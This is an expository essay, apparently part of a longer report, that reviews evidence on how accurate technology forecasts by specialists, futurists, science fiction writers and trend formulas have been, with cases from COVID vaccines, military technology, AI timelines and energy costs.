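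The published version, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu's *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (2022), used 234 scores from fifteen questions and found no significant difference between specialists, forecasters and aggregates. The source of a forecast explained only 0.5% of the variation in scores.

This near-tie is a better result for the specialists than it looks, because the researchers chose the forecasters for past accuracy and the specialists for credentials. A panel of vaccine specialists with equally good forecasting records might have beaten the forecasters. The comparison also understates any real difference between the groups, because everyone could see the combined forecast during the last few days of each round and revise towards it.

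Both groups expected vaccines to arrive later and work less well than they did. In June, their combined median forecast for the first approval in the US or the European Union was May 2021. They gave a 12% chance that a vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy by 10 December 2020, when the researchers recorded 95% efficacy for the Pfizer vaccine. The US authorised it for emergency use the next day. By September, their median date for US emergency authorisation had moved to January 2021, only a few weeks late.

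### Why past vaccine programmes were a poor guide

*Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* surveyed more than 1,000 virus researchers in May 2020. Most thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months, though they knew that new vaccines usually take about ten years to develop and that even the accelerated Ebola vaccine took five. They also picked the Oxford and Moderna vaccines as the two most promising, and both succeeded. Their knowledge was less useful for predicting treatments, since they didn't expect much from dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. Two months later, a trial showed that it reduced deaths.

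Specialists had therefore made most of the necessary adjustment to the usual vaccine timetable. The first vaccines won approval 326 days after scientists sequenced the virus's genome, according to *Pandemic preparedness and response*. The specialists in Kimmelman's survey expected people at high risk to get a vaccine about 15 months after sequencing. Their forecast was a few months too late, while one based on the usual timetable would have been wrong by years.

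The remaining error probably came from treating past delays as if the science required them. A company ordinarily finishes one trial before paying for the next, then waits for enough volunteers to catch the disease, and often can't justify building factories until it knows that the vaccine works. In 2020, governments provided enormous funding, developers ran trial phases in parallel, and the virus was so common that infections accumulated quickly. Vaccine specialists had long experience of the slow process but little of what happened when these obstacles disappeared. Kane and colleagues warned in their 2020 paper that past vaccine development might be a poor guide.

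Generalists could make the same mistake. Saloni Dattani, then a PhD student in psychiatric genetics, argued in UnHerd (2020) that superforecasters had anchored on peacetime timelines and listened to experts who were trying to manage expectations. Since May, Dattani had expected a vaccine to get emergency authorisation by the end of the year, citing the funding, the overlapping trials and the virus's slow mutation. This is only one forecaster, and readers know about the forecast because it came true, but Dattani's reasons were about how this programme differed from earlier ones.

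The late forecasts weren't necessarily unreasonable. If the first large trial had failed, as the specialists thought fairly likely, their dates might have been about right. We can't tell from one outcome how likely a fast vaccine was. The Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, a model that used estimates from expert interviews, gave a 50% chance of an approvable vaccine by the end of April 2021, and its results changed greatly with more optimistic or pessimistic inputs.

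The vaccine case applies best to technologies whose main steps are understood but whose speed depends on money and urgency. A specialist forecasting a new type of nuclear reactor could look at how long earlier types took and estimate how much of that time went to engineering and how much to waiting for funding or permission. If a government promised to pay for several designs at once and license them in parallel, the waiting could become much shorter. A generalist who knew only the average construction time could not estimate how much shorter.

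## Past technology predictions by famous scientists, futurists and expert panels

One of the best-known bad forecasts by a great scientist was also about nuclear power. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards he realised that if a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those could break up other nuclei and the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934, and in December 1942 he watched the first nuclear reactor start up in Chicago.

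Both men were brilliant physicists, though people often tell this story as a warning against experts. Rutherford knew far more about nuclei than Szilard, who had only recently turned to the subject. Rutherford's reasoning was also sound for the reactions he had studied, which used far more energy than they released because nearly all the particles fired at a target missed. Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and he wrongly suspected beryllium. His idea became practical only after scientists discovered, in 1938 and 1939, that uranium nuclei split and give off neutrons. If uranium didn't do this, Rutherford's remark would seem sensible and few people would have heard of Szilard's patent.

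Anecdotes like this can't show who forecasts well, because people remember only the dramatic ones. In a review of long-range forecasting, Open Philanthropy observed that writers who think it is feasible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. Physicists who never considered atomic power made no forecast that could be quoted as a mistake. A fair test needs a whole set of forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out, so that researchers can calculate the share that were correct.

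### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn had co-founded. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with backgrounds in industry and academic science to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that threshold, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

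The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Of the four worst-rated, two were about human hibernation, one was about using nuclear explosives for mining and power, and one was about cheap ground-based missile defence. The last two were close to nuclear strategy, the field in which Kahn had made his name. Kahn may not have written those two himself, because the list was the work of a whole institute, but they show that an organisation with deep knowledge of a subject can still be badly wrong about it.

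Accuracy varied most by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or fewer in each of the other eight, which included defence, health, materials and aerospace. Albright attributes this to the steady trends computing had already shown in 1967. Its capabilities were growing and its costs were falling, which let more people experiment and kept the trends going. Kahn and Wiener could foresee more computers in offices without special insight by following these trends, but they had no trend to follow for human hibernation.

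They were also extremely overconfident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation had a great likelihood of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser considered whether this implied a hit rate below 90%, but they also gave a shorter list of "less likely" possibilities with chances of up to about 83%, so the main 100 must have seemed more likely than that. Someone who puts 90% on every forecast and is right 45% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.90 on the 0 to 2 scale, where lower is better. That is much worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time.

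It's hard to say whether 45% is a good hit rate. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were, so there is no baseline. Forecasters can easily reach 90% by predicting things that are almost certain, while someone who predicts ten technological revolutions and gets four right may be extraordinarily good.

### Three science fiction writers

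In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned an audit of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right about it. Arb Research, the consultancy behind the review of superforecasters and domain experts, did the audit. It collected 475 files covering about a third of the writers' essays, interviews and other non-fiction, extracted the predictions, and marked each as right or wrong, with a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses.

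Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He excludes ambiguous cases and near misses when calculating the share that were right. The fourth column of the table counts them all as wrong, which gives the lowest possible share.

| Writer | Right / wrong / ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous and near misses | Share right, counting them as wrong | Share right among difficult predictions |
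|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Arb called a prediction difficult if it went beyond the trend of its time or was unusually detailed. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. But he also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke expected satellites to let people contact friends anywhere without knowing where they were, but in 1949 he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein correctly predicted that nobody would invent time travel, but wrongly predicted the end of cancer, tooth decay and the common cold.

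All three were clever and technically educated. Clarke had studied physics and mathematics and had proposed communications satellites in 1945, Asimov had a doctorate in chemistry, and Heinlein had trained as a naval officer. This may help explain Clarke's success with satellites, but it doesn't explain why Heinlein did so much worse than the others. Karnofsky's impression was that Heinlein made outlandish predictions about space travel and balanced them with safe predictions that impossible things wouldn't happen. Three people are too few to show whether this habit or a difference in ability or knowledge caused his worse record.

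### Futurists and industry insiders

In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu checked the accuracy of professional futurists. Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which prevented cherry-picking. Most had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of those with enough scorable predictions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right on 4 of 59 (7%), the physicist Michio Kaku on 3%, and the business author Patrick Dixon on 10%.

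Kaku's score is the most relevant to whether expertise helps. He argued that his 1997 book would be more accurate than other futurists' work because he was a research physicist and had interviewed more than 150 scientists. But he was mostly forecasting computing, medicine and materials, where he was a generalist with good contacts. He expected new kinds of computer to make the microprocessor obsolete by 2020. Access to experts doesn't seem to have helped him much, perhaps because scientists who are enthusiastic about their own work are bad at predicting how long it will take.

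Luu blames two habits for most of the failures. One is applying a single large idea to everything, as the forecasters Tetlock called hedgehogs did. Kurzweil's idea was that technological progress accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed one year, so remaining life expectancy would no longer shrink as people aged. Luu found that the actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration.

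The other habit is relying on what Luu calls a "cocktail party" understanding of the subject. Dixon correctly extrapolated that phone lines would become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. A telephone engineer might have asked whether homes would need the extra lines, given that mobile phones and digital connections were also improving.

For comparison, Luu looked at people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge, who worked at Amazon and then Google, made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about software over the next five to ten years, and got about half right. Microsoft executives gave few dates in their internal memos from the 1990s, but they foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. Luu attributes both successes to deep knowledge of the field and a constant supply of information from inside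 large technology companies.

These cases favour specialists, but Luu acknowledges picking them from memory because they had been right. This method would find some successful insiders even if most were wrong. The insiders were also forecasting shorter periods than most of the futurists, and Microsoft could influence what happened in its own industry. Inside knowledge didn't guarantee accuracy either. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive when Apple launched the iPhone, had similar access to information but dismissed the phone's chances of winning a significant share of the market.

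Luu gave only one perfect score, to the economist Bryan Caplan, who used a different method. Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by waiting for someone to predict something dramatic and betting against it. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month. His record shows that a forecaster can be accurate without special knowledge of each subject by expecting little change and choosing questions carefully. But a forecaster who only bets against dramatic changes will never predict the few that happen.

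### Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky thinks the science fiction writers' record is good enough to justify taking long-range forecasts seriously. They wrote casually, gave no probabilities and hardly weighed any evidence, yet two of the three got nearly half of their predictions right over 30 years or more. Modern AI forecasts involve thousands of hours of work, surveys of researchers and calibration training. He expects these forecasts to be more accurate, but argues that their conclusions would be important even if they were right only as often as Asimov.

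Luu thinks Karnofsky overstates the forecasters' accuracy at every step. Leaving out near misses raises the hit rate, because near misses should count as misses. Some of the predictions scored as right were hardly predictions. Arb gave full marks to a series of questions Asimov asked about whether computers would spoil professional sport, and to a statement that computers "may well" foster human creativity, which no outcome could have proved wrong.

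Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about Kurzweil, using the same data. Stuart Armstrong had organised volunteers to rate Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky reports that for 2009 about as many ratings were true or weakly true as false or weakly false, and that for 2019 the false ratings outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. He calls this record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu points out that volunteers could choose which predictions to rate, so adding up all their ratings is misleading. When Luu averaged the ratings for each 2019 prediction, only 3 of 105 rounded to "true" and 32 were clearly false.

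Luu's arithmetic is right, and the stricter count is the better guide for anyone who plans to act on a forecast as written. Karnofsky's more modest claim, that the writers weren't guessing blindly, holds up better. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above the professional futurists after corrections for near misses. But neither audit has a baseline, such as what an ordinary engineer in 1964 would have predicted, so the audits can't show how much foresight the correct predictions required.

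Luu also argues that, although accurate forecasters state probabilities and train in calibration, this effort can't fix a forecast if the number it most depends on is a guess. This is consistent with the Good Judgment Project's results, where training and knowledge both helped. It also means that a technical report's length is a poor sign of its accuracy.

### Which forecasting methods worked

The largest audit covers forecasts by companies, governments and academics. The US Defense Department wanted a benchmark for new forecasting tools, so it hired a consultancy, the Tauri Group, to check old technology forecasts. The first project verified 310 forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger, later project led by Carie Mullins. Her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092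 specific enough to assess, and checked 1,055 against later evidence.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau, Mullins and a fourth colleague also tested nine features of forecasts, including the technology, the method, the number of years ahead and the type of publication. They found that only the method and the number of years ahead had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2010, the event had to happen between 2007 and 2013.

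Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that, by this test, forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time and those for eleven years or more only 14%. The success rate fell even though the rule gives longer forecasts more room for error. A twenty-year forecast can be six years early or late and still succeed, compared with eighteen months for a five-year forecast.

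Forecasts made with quantitative methods, such as extrapolating a measured trend, were more accurate than those made with qualitative ones. But events predicted by gathering experts' opinions were more likely to eventually happen. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The vaccine specialists of 2020 fit this pattern, since most of them thought a vaccine was likely but expected it later than it came.

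The difference may arise because specialists know what is physically possible and which laboratories are working on it, but dates also depend on funding, suppliers, regulators and customers. A trend line already reflects the past effects of all these factors. Alternatively, experts may choose safer events to predict. An expert panel that predicts better batteries will be right, but the prediction doesn't show much insight.

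The results also compare methods, not people. A chemist who extrapolates battery prices counts as using a quantitative method, and her knowledge may have helped her choose the right price series. The finding is therefore a good reason to ask specialists for data as well as opinions, but little reason to replace them with generalists. Researchers have separately studied whether specialists' own estimates beat simple cost formulas, mainly in energy.

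Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, so this sample doesn't support the popular belief that technologists are always too optimistic. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest. New Space Economy reports that six of the eight methods beat random guessing, but that Mullins couldn't build a model to predict which individual forecasts would succeed. Much of the variation came from luck or something the team hadn't measured. The forecasters' intelligence was not among the nine features.

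### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable conclusion about long-range forecasts. They searched for writing from the 1990s that described warfare in about 2020 and found five sources with enough technical detail: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a Brookings Institution book, the findings of an Army study group and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 forecasts, including one that robotic ground vehicles would serve as scouts.

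Ten senior Army scientists with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience rated the forecasts in their areas of competence, giving 637 ratings in all. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, any developed country had a fully tested version of the technology, a company was selling it, or a military was using it, even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts received partial credit, though most ratings were 0 or 1. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti decided the rating by favouring the prevailing view, the most knowledgeable judges and any clear published evidence.

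The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about information (sensors, command systems, cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, and those about physical things such as weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 36 of the 38 information forecasts were right, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0044). With a stricter cut-off, the gap was smaller but still statistically significant (p = 0.035).

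This matches Albright's result for computing, though the gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The weakest category, weapons fired at visible targets, scored 0.50. Its nine forecasts include two contradictory pairs. One source predicted electromagnetic guns on aircraft and another predicted that there would be none, and the sources disagreed in the same way about laser weapons. One forecast in each pair had to be largely wrong, so the pairs pulled the category's average towards 0.50 however well the individual authors did.

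Kott and Perconti passed a forecast if the technology existed by 2020, even if it had arrived fifteen years early, whereas Fye and colleagues asked whether it arrived close to the predicted date. Kott and Perconti's judges were also rating Army-related technology for the Army's own laboratory, two years before the deadline and using only public information. The much higher overall score in their study therefore doesn't mean that military forecasters are five times as good as those in Fye and colleagues' sample, whose long-range forecasts succeeded 14% of the time.

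Two smaller studies that Kott and Perconti cite show the same contrast between predicting whether something will happen and predicting when. In 1981, researchers predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. TechCast, a forecasting project, asked experts when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and reported that its ten-year forecasts were typically off by one to three years. That is far more accurate than the Tauri results would suggest, but TechCast apparently relied on experts to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

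### Predictions of human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to*, which covered 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, no matter when it was made. Armstrong and Sotala couldn't tell experts' dates from those of non-experts, or from the dates in earlier predictions that had already failed.

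Brilliant specialists have been wrong. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person could do. Armstrong and Sotala, like Kahneman and Klein, blamed such errors on a lack of feedback, since nobody finds out for decades whether a predicted date for human-level AI was right.

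The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake, however. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet as marking who was an expert, when it recorded how people had arrived at their dates. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, futurists and researchers who worked on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, and everyone else gave later ones. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it, so the early dates may reflect who joins the field rather than what they learn there.

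Progress in AI since 2012 has made some of these predictions look more plausible. The best systems then were only beginning to recognise objects in photographs reliably, while AI models now hold conversations, write working software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Simon and others who expected human-level AI before 2000 were still wrong. But a forecaster who said in 2005 that it would take 25 years gave a date of 2030, which seemed fanciful to many specialists at the time and no longer does. If people keep predicting human-level AI "in about twenty years", one of them may eventually be right without necessarily knowing more than those who were wrong earlier.

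Kurzweil's record is the hardest for the audits to score. He had long predicted human-level AI in 2029, and Karnofsky noted in 2022 that he would look prescient, though a little early, if AI transforms the world this century. Kurzweil used the same accelerating curve to reach wildly wrong dates for life expectancy and perhaps a good one for AI. One success wouldn't make the method reliable, but counting every prediction equally would ignore how much more this one matters than most of the others. Researchers have surveyed AI specialists more systematically since 2016, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

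### Why scores for the same forecasts differ

Much of the disagreement between audits comes from the wording of old predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded a company with Kurzweil, claimed that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions had come true. Luu scored the same Wikipedia list at 7%. Such a gap is possible because many of the predictions are that a technology will exist or be common, with neither term defined. Kurzweil expected a phone that translates speech in the early 2000s. That prediction failed by its date, but it would count as a success today if the scorer ignored the date.

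Measured accuracy also depends on how much partial credit the scoring gives. Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts are 76% accurate on average, 81% accurate if half right counts as right, and 89% accurate if a forecast only has to point towards research that has made progress and still attracts investment. The last standard would reward someone who predicted fusion power for 2020, since governments and companies still fund fusion research. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats before scoring, so "possible if the research succeeds" became "will be available". This made the forecasts easier to judge but discarded the forecasters' uncertainty, which a Brier score would have used.

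Judges also know what happened, which can make a prediction seem more precise than it was. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", now reads like a description of the internet and its optical cables, but a judge who had never seen the internet might not have found it so precise. Judges with the same hindsight also disagree with each other. Muehlhauser notes that Albright's eight panellists differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had occurred. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an AI model extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article using Arb's rules. The model gave the same score as Arb on 7 of the 10 predictions both identified, and was generally harsher.

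Forecasters' intelligence is even harder to determine from these records. The studies did not include reasoning tests of Rutherford, Kahn or Kaku, and eminence is a weak substitute because it also reflects luck, ambition, age and the ability to attract attention. Attracting attention may go with worse forecasting, as it did among Tetlock's experts. Few people become famous scientists without high ability, which also restricts the range of intelligence that can be compared. The audits allow fairer comparisons between kinds of technology and kinds of method.

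Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by writing dated predictions and not editing them afterwards. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did this on 1 January 2018 with predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050. A year later, he published his first assessment beside the unedited originals in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), and he planned to repeat it every year. Scoring his own predictions is not ideal, but the dates let others score them too.

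## Energy costs: specialists' estimates against trend formulas

Energy is one of the few fields in which specialists have long made predictions with dates and numbers. Governments want to know what solar panels and reactors will cost in ten or twenty years, so researchers have formally questioned engineers about these costs since the 2000s. Enough time has passed to compare some of the engineers' estimates with actual costs and with the predictions of formulas that extend past trends.

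### How an expert elicitation works

Researchers call this procedure expert elicitation. According to Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, specialists give carefully reasoned estimates of something uncertain in their own field, often as probabilities. Morgan, a professor of engineering and public policy, warns against using it as a cheap replacement for research.

Many energy elicitations consist of long interviews with fewer than 20 people, which lets the interviewer clear up misunderstandings. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) instead reports a 2015 online survey that 163 wind specialists completed. The researchers couldn't follow up on odd answers as easily, but they had enough respondents to compare different kinds of expert. They had also identified some respondents in advance as leading experts.

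The researchers then ask for percentiles instead of a single number. The wind experts gave three figures for the future levelized cost of electricity from a typical project, which is the price the project must earn per megawatt-hour over its life to pay for building, running and financing it. They gave a low figure, with a 10% chance that the real cost would be lower, a median, and a high figure, with a 10% chance that the real cost would be higher. If an expert is well calibrated, the real cost will fall between the low and high figures about 80% of the time.

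Researchers also try to reduce bias. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a guide to the method, warns about anchoring, the habit of picking a starting number and then adjusting it too little. Many interviewers therefore ask for the extremes before the best guess, unlike in the British COVID-19 survey. The guide also recommends asking experts to write down their reasons.

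A questionnaire can accidentally anchor respondents' estimates. In 2015, Wiser's team gave respondents a default figure for the cost of wind power in 2014, which they could change. Most kept it. When the team repeated the survey in 2020, everyone had to enter their own starting figure.

Finally, the researchers combine the answers. The wind team mainly used the median answer to each question, because some people had probably misread the questions and a few strange answers barely move a median. But medians can hide disagreement. Suppose three experts give ranges of $40–50, $50–60 and $70–80. The median low figure is $50 and the median high figure is $60, so the combined range is no wider than any one expert's. Averaging the three probability distributions would give a range of roughly $42–78, which better reflects their disagreement.

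### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936, the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. The formula is cost = *a* × *x*^(−*b*), where *x* is cumulative production and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to past data. The percentage fall with each doubling is called the learning rate and equals 1 − 2^(−*b*).

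Suppose a product has a learning rate of 20% and costs $100 per unit when cumulative production reaches 1,000. The unit cost falls to $80 at 2,000 units and $64 at 4,000. At 8,000 units, after three doublings, it is about $51 (0.8³ × $100). Doublings come more slowly as a product ages, because going from one million units to two million requires making another million.

Moore's law was originally an observation about computer chips. Under the general form of the law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however much of it people make.

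The two laws give the same forecast if production grows at a steady rate. If production doubles every three years, as solar panel production was doing around 2010, a 20% fall per doubling is about 7% a year. The forecasts differ when the growth rate changes. If production starts doubling every two years, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by nearly 11% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 7%.

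Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to data up to a past year and comparing its forecasts for later years with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

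Forecasting error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Errors also grew with time. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

These results may overstate how accurate the formulas would be in real use. Wright's law predicts cost from production, and the hindcasts used actual production figures. Someone using it today also has to forecast production. The researchers could include only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data, which leaves out products that failed early.

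### Six technologies in 2019

Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon compared specialists' forecasts directly with those from formulas in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). Their database included 25 sets of specialists' answers, collected between 2007 and 2016. Only six technologies had both specialists' estimates and observed costs to compare. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists them as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that splits water to make hydrogen.

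The researchers made the formula forecasts using four methods based on Wright's or Moore's law. They forecast as if from various past years, up to ten years ahead, and compared the results with actual costs in 2019. Each forecast was a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The trend formulas did better than the experts overall. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the formulas' ranges were much more likely to contain the 2019 cost. A range can do this just by being very wide, but the formulas' medians were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies.

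Both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, making costs fall faster than expected.

The formulas' five wins out of six are weaker evidence than they seem because the technologies were related. Two were kinds of wind power, two were kinds of electrolyser, and the same climate policies affected most of the six in the same decade. The study is therefore closer to two or three independent tests than to six. The researchers warn against concluding that formulas beat experts in most cases, and some of the experts' ranges contained the real cost.

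The evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow is stronger, because the same problem appears elsewhere. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, an analysis of 16 energy elicitations with 169 experts, calls overconfidence a persistent problem. Academics and public-sector experts generally expressed less confidence than industry experts. In Meng and colleagues' 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the formulas'.

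Experts may also hold back from forecasts that sound extreme. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz in 2021 that they risk "getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in costs in ten years, although solar power costs have fallen that fast. If he is right, some specialists may privately expect faster progress than they report, and better questions about percentiles won't correct that.

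*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies showing that many cost forecasts are still too high, especially for solar panels and batteries. That finding is about projections in general, not specialists compared with formulas. Way and colleagues (2022) used formulas that they had checked against the history of more than 50 technologies, and concluded that switching quickly to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping a fossil fuel system. A government that relied on overly high cost estimates might reject that switch as unaffordable.

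### Wind power in 2015 and 2020

The wind survey gives a closer view of what specialists got wrong. Five years after it, the team compared the forecasts with estimates of what had happened:

| | Onshore wind | Offshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | Costs fell 10–20% per doubling of capacity | Costs rose between 2000 and 2014 |
| Fall in cost from 2014 to 2019 | 28–36% | 28–49% |
| Fall per doubling from 2014 to 2019 | 35–46% | 14–33% |

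Costs fell below the median expert's low-cost estimate, which was supposed to have only a 10% chance of being too high. The researchers had asked the experts to ignore interest rates and steel prices, both of which then fell, but this explains only a small part of the gap, perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind.

The experts were right that larger turbines would be the most important cause of lower costs, but they underestimated how quickly turbines would grow. They expected a typical European offshore turbine to go from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 megawatts in 2030. By 2019 it had already reached 7 megawatts, almost half the expected growth in less than a third of the time. They may also have underestimated the effect of auctions, in which developers compete to offer the lowest price.

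Onshore wind costs fell two to four times as fast per doubling as they had historically, so a formula extending the old trend would have missed by about as much as the median expert did.

Offshore wind is the best evidence in these studies that specialists can foresee changes that a formula can't. Costs had been rising for more than a decade, and a formula fitted to those years would probably have predicted further rises. Specialists predicted a fall. They greatly underestimated its size, but their forecast would still have served planners better than extending the trend. This is only one case, though, and the direction of a change is easier to predict than its speed.

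For offshore wind, the leading experts forecast costs more accurately than the rest. For onshore wind, the better forecasters tended to understand whole wind farms or the market, not just one component, and to know several regions of the world. The kind of organisation they worked for made no difference. The onshore result fits Tetlock's finding that people who draw on several ideas forecast better than those who rely on one.

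But the more accurate experts were also more optimistic, and when costs fall faster than almost anyone expected, optimists score well whether or not they understand the subject better. The more accurate experts also left a wider gap between their median and low-cost estimates. This is a better sign of judgment because it means they took the possibility of a large surprise more seriously.

The 2020 survey drew 140 responses. The experts expected the cost of wind power to fall by 37 to 49% by 2050, to about half of what the 2015 experts had predicted. Most of that difference came from the lower starting point, since both groups expected similar percentage falls. For onshore wind, the new median forecast implied a learning rate of 13%, close to the long-run average and far below the rate of the previous five years. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*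 gives the 2020 experts' low-cost case as a fall of 54 to 64% by 2050. If they were as overconfident as the 2015 group, even that range could be too narrow.

### Where trend formulas break down

Solar panels are close to ideal for a trend formula because there are decades of price data and factories make millions of nearly identical units, so an improvement in one factory can spread to all the others. Many energy technologies have neither advantage.

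Many earlier researchers used data on geothermal power that covered only 0.3 doublings of capacity. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, cite the usual advice that a learning rate should be based on at least three doublings. They therefore listed all 514 plants built over seventy years and found costs for 206 of them. Worldwide, costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity (90% confidence interval about 3 to 41%).

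Interviews with 51 specialists helped explain why. Developers used the hottest and most accessible sites first, so later plants had to drill in worse places. Each plant also has to suit the rock at its site, and much of what drilling crews learn is hard to pass on to crews elsewhere. In the United States, where many sites are similar and the oil industry supplies skilled drillers, costs fell by about 18% with each national doubling, while in New Zealand they rose by 53%.

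Specialists can also be too optimistic. A 2024 International Energy Agency report that used expert elicitation projected that geothermal costs would fall by up to 80% by 2035. Mueller and colleagues doubt this, given the historical record. New drilling methods could still prove Mueller and colleagues wrong, but a forecast that breaks so sharply from the past needs a specific justification.

Nuclear construction costs have followed different trends in different countries. In the United States, where utilities customised reactors to each site, costs rose as more were built. In France and South Korea, which repeatedly built standard designs, costs stayed stable or fell. A formula can extend any of these trends, but it can't predict which one a government's own programme will resemble. A nuclear engineer who knows the design, the suppliers and the regulator has a better chance of judging that.

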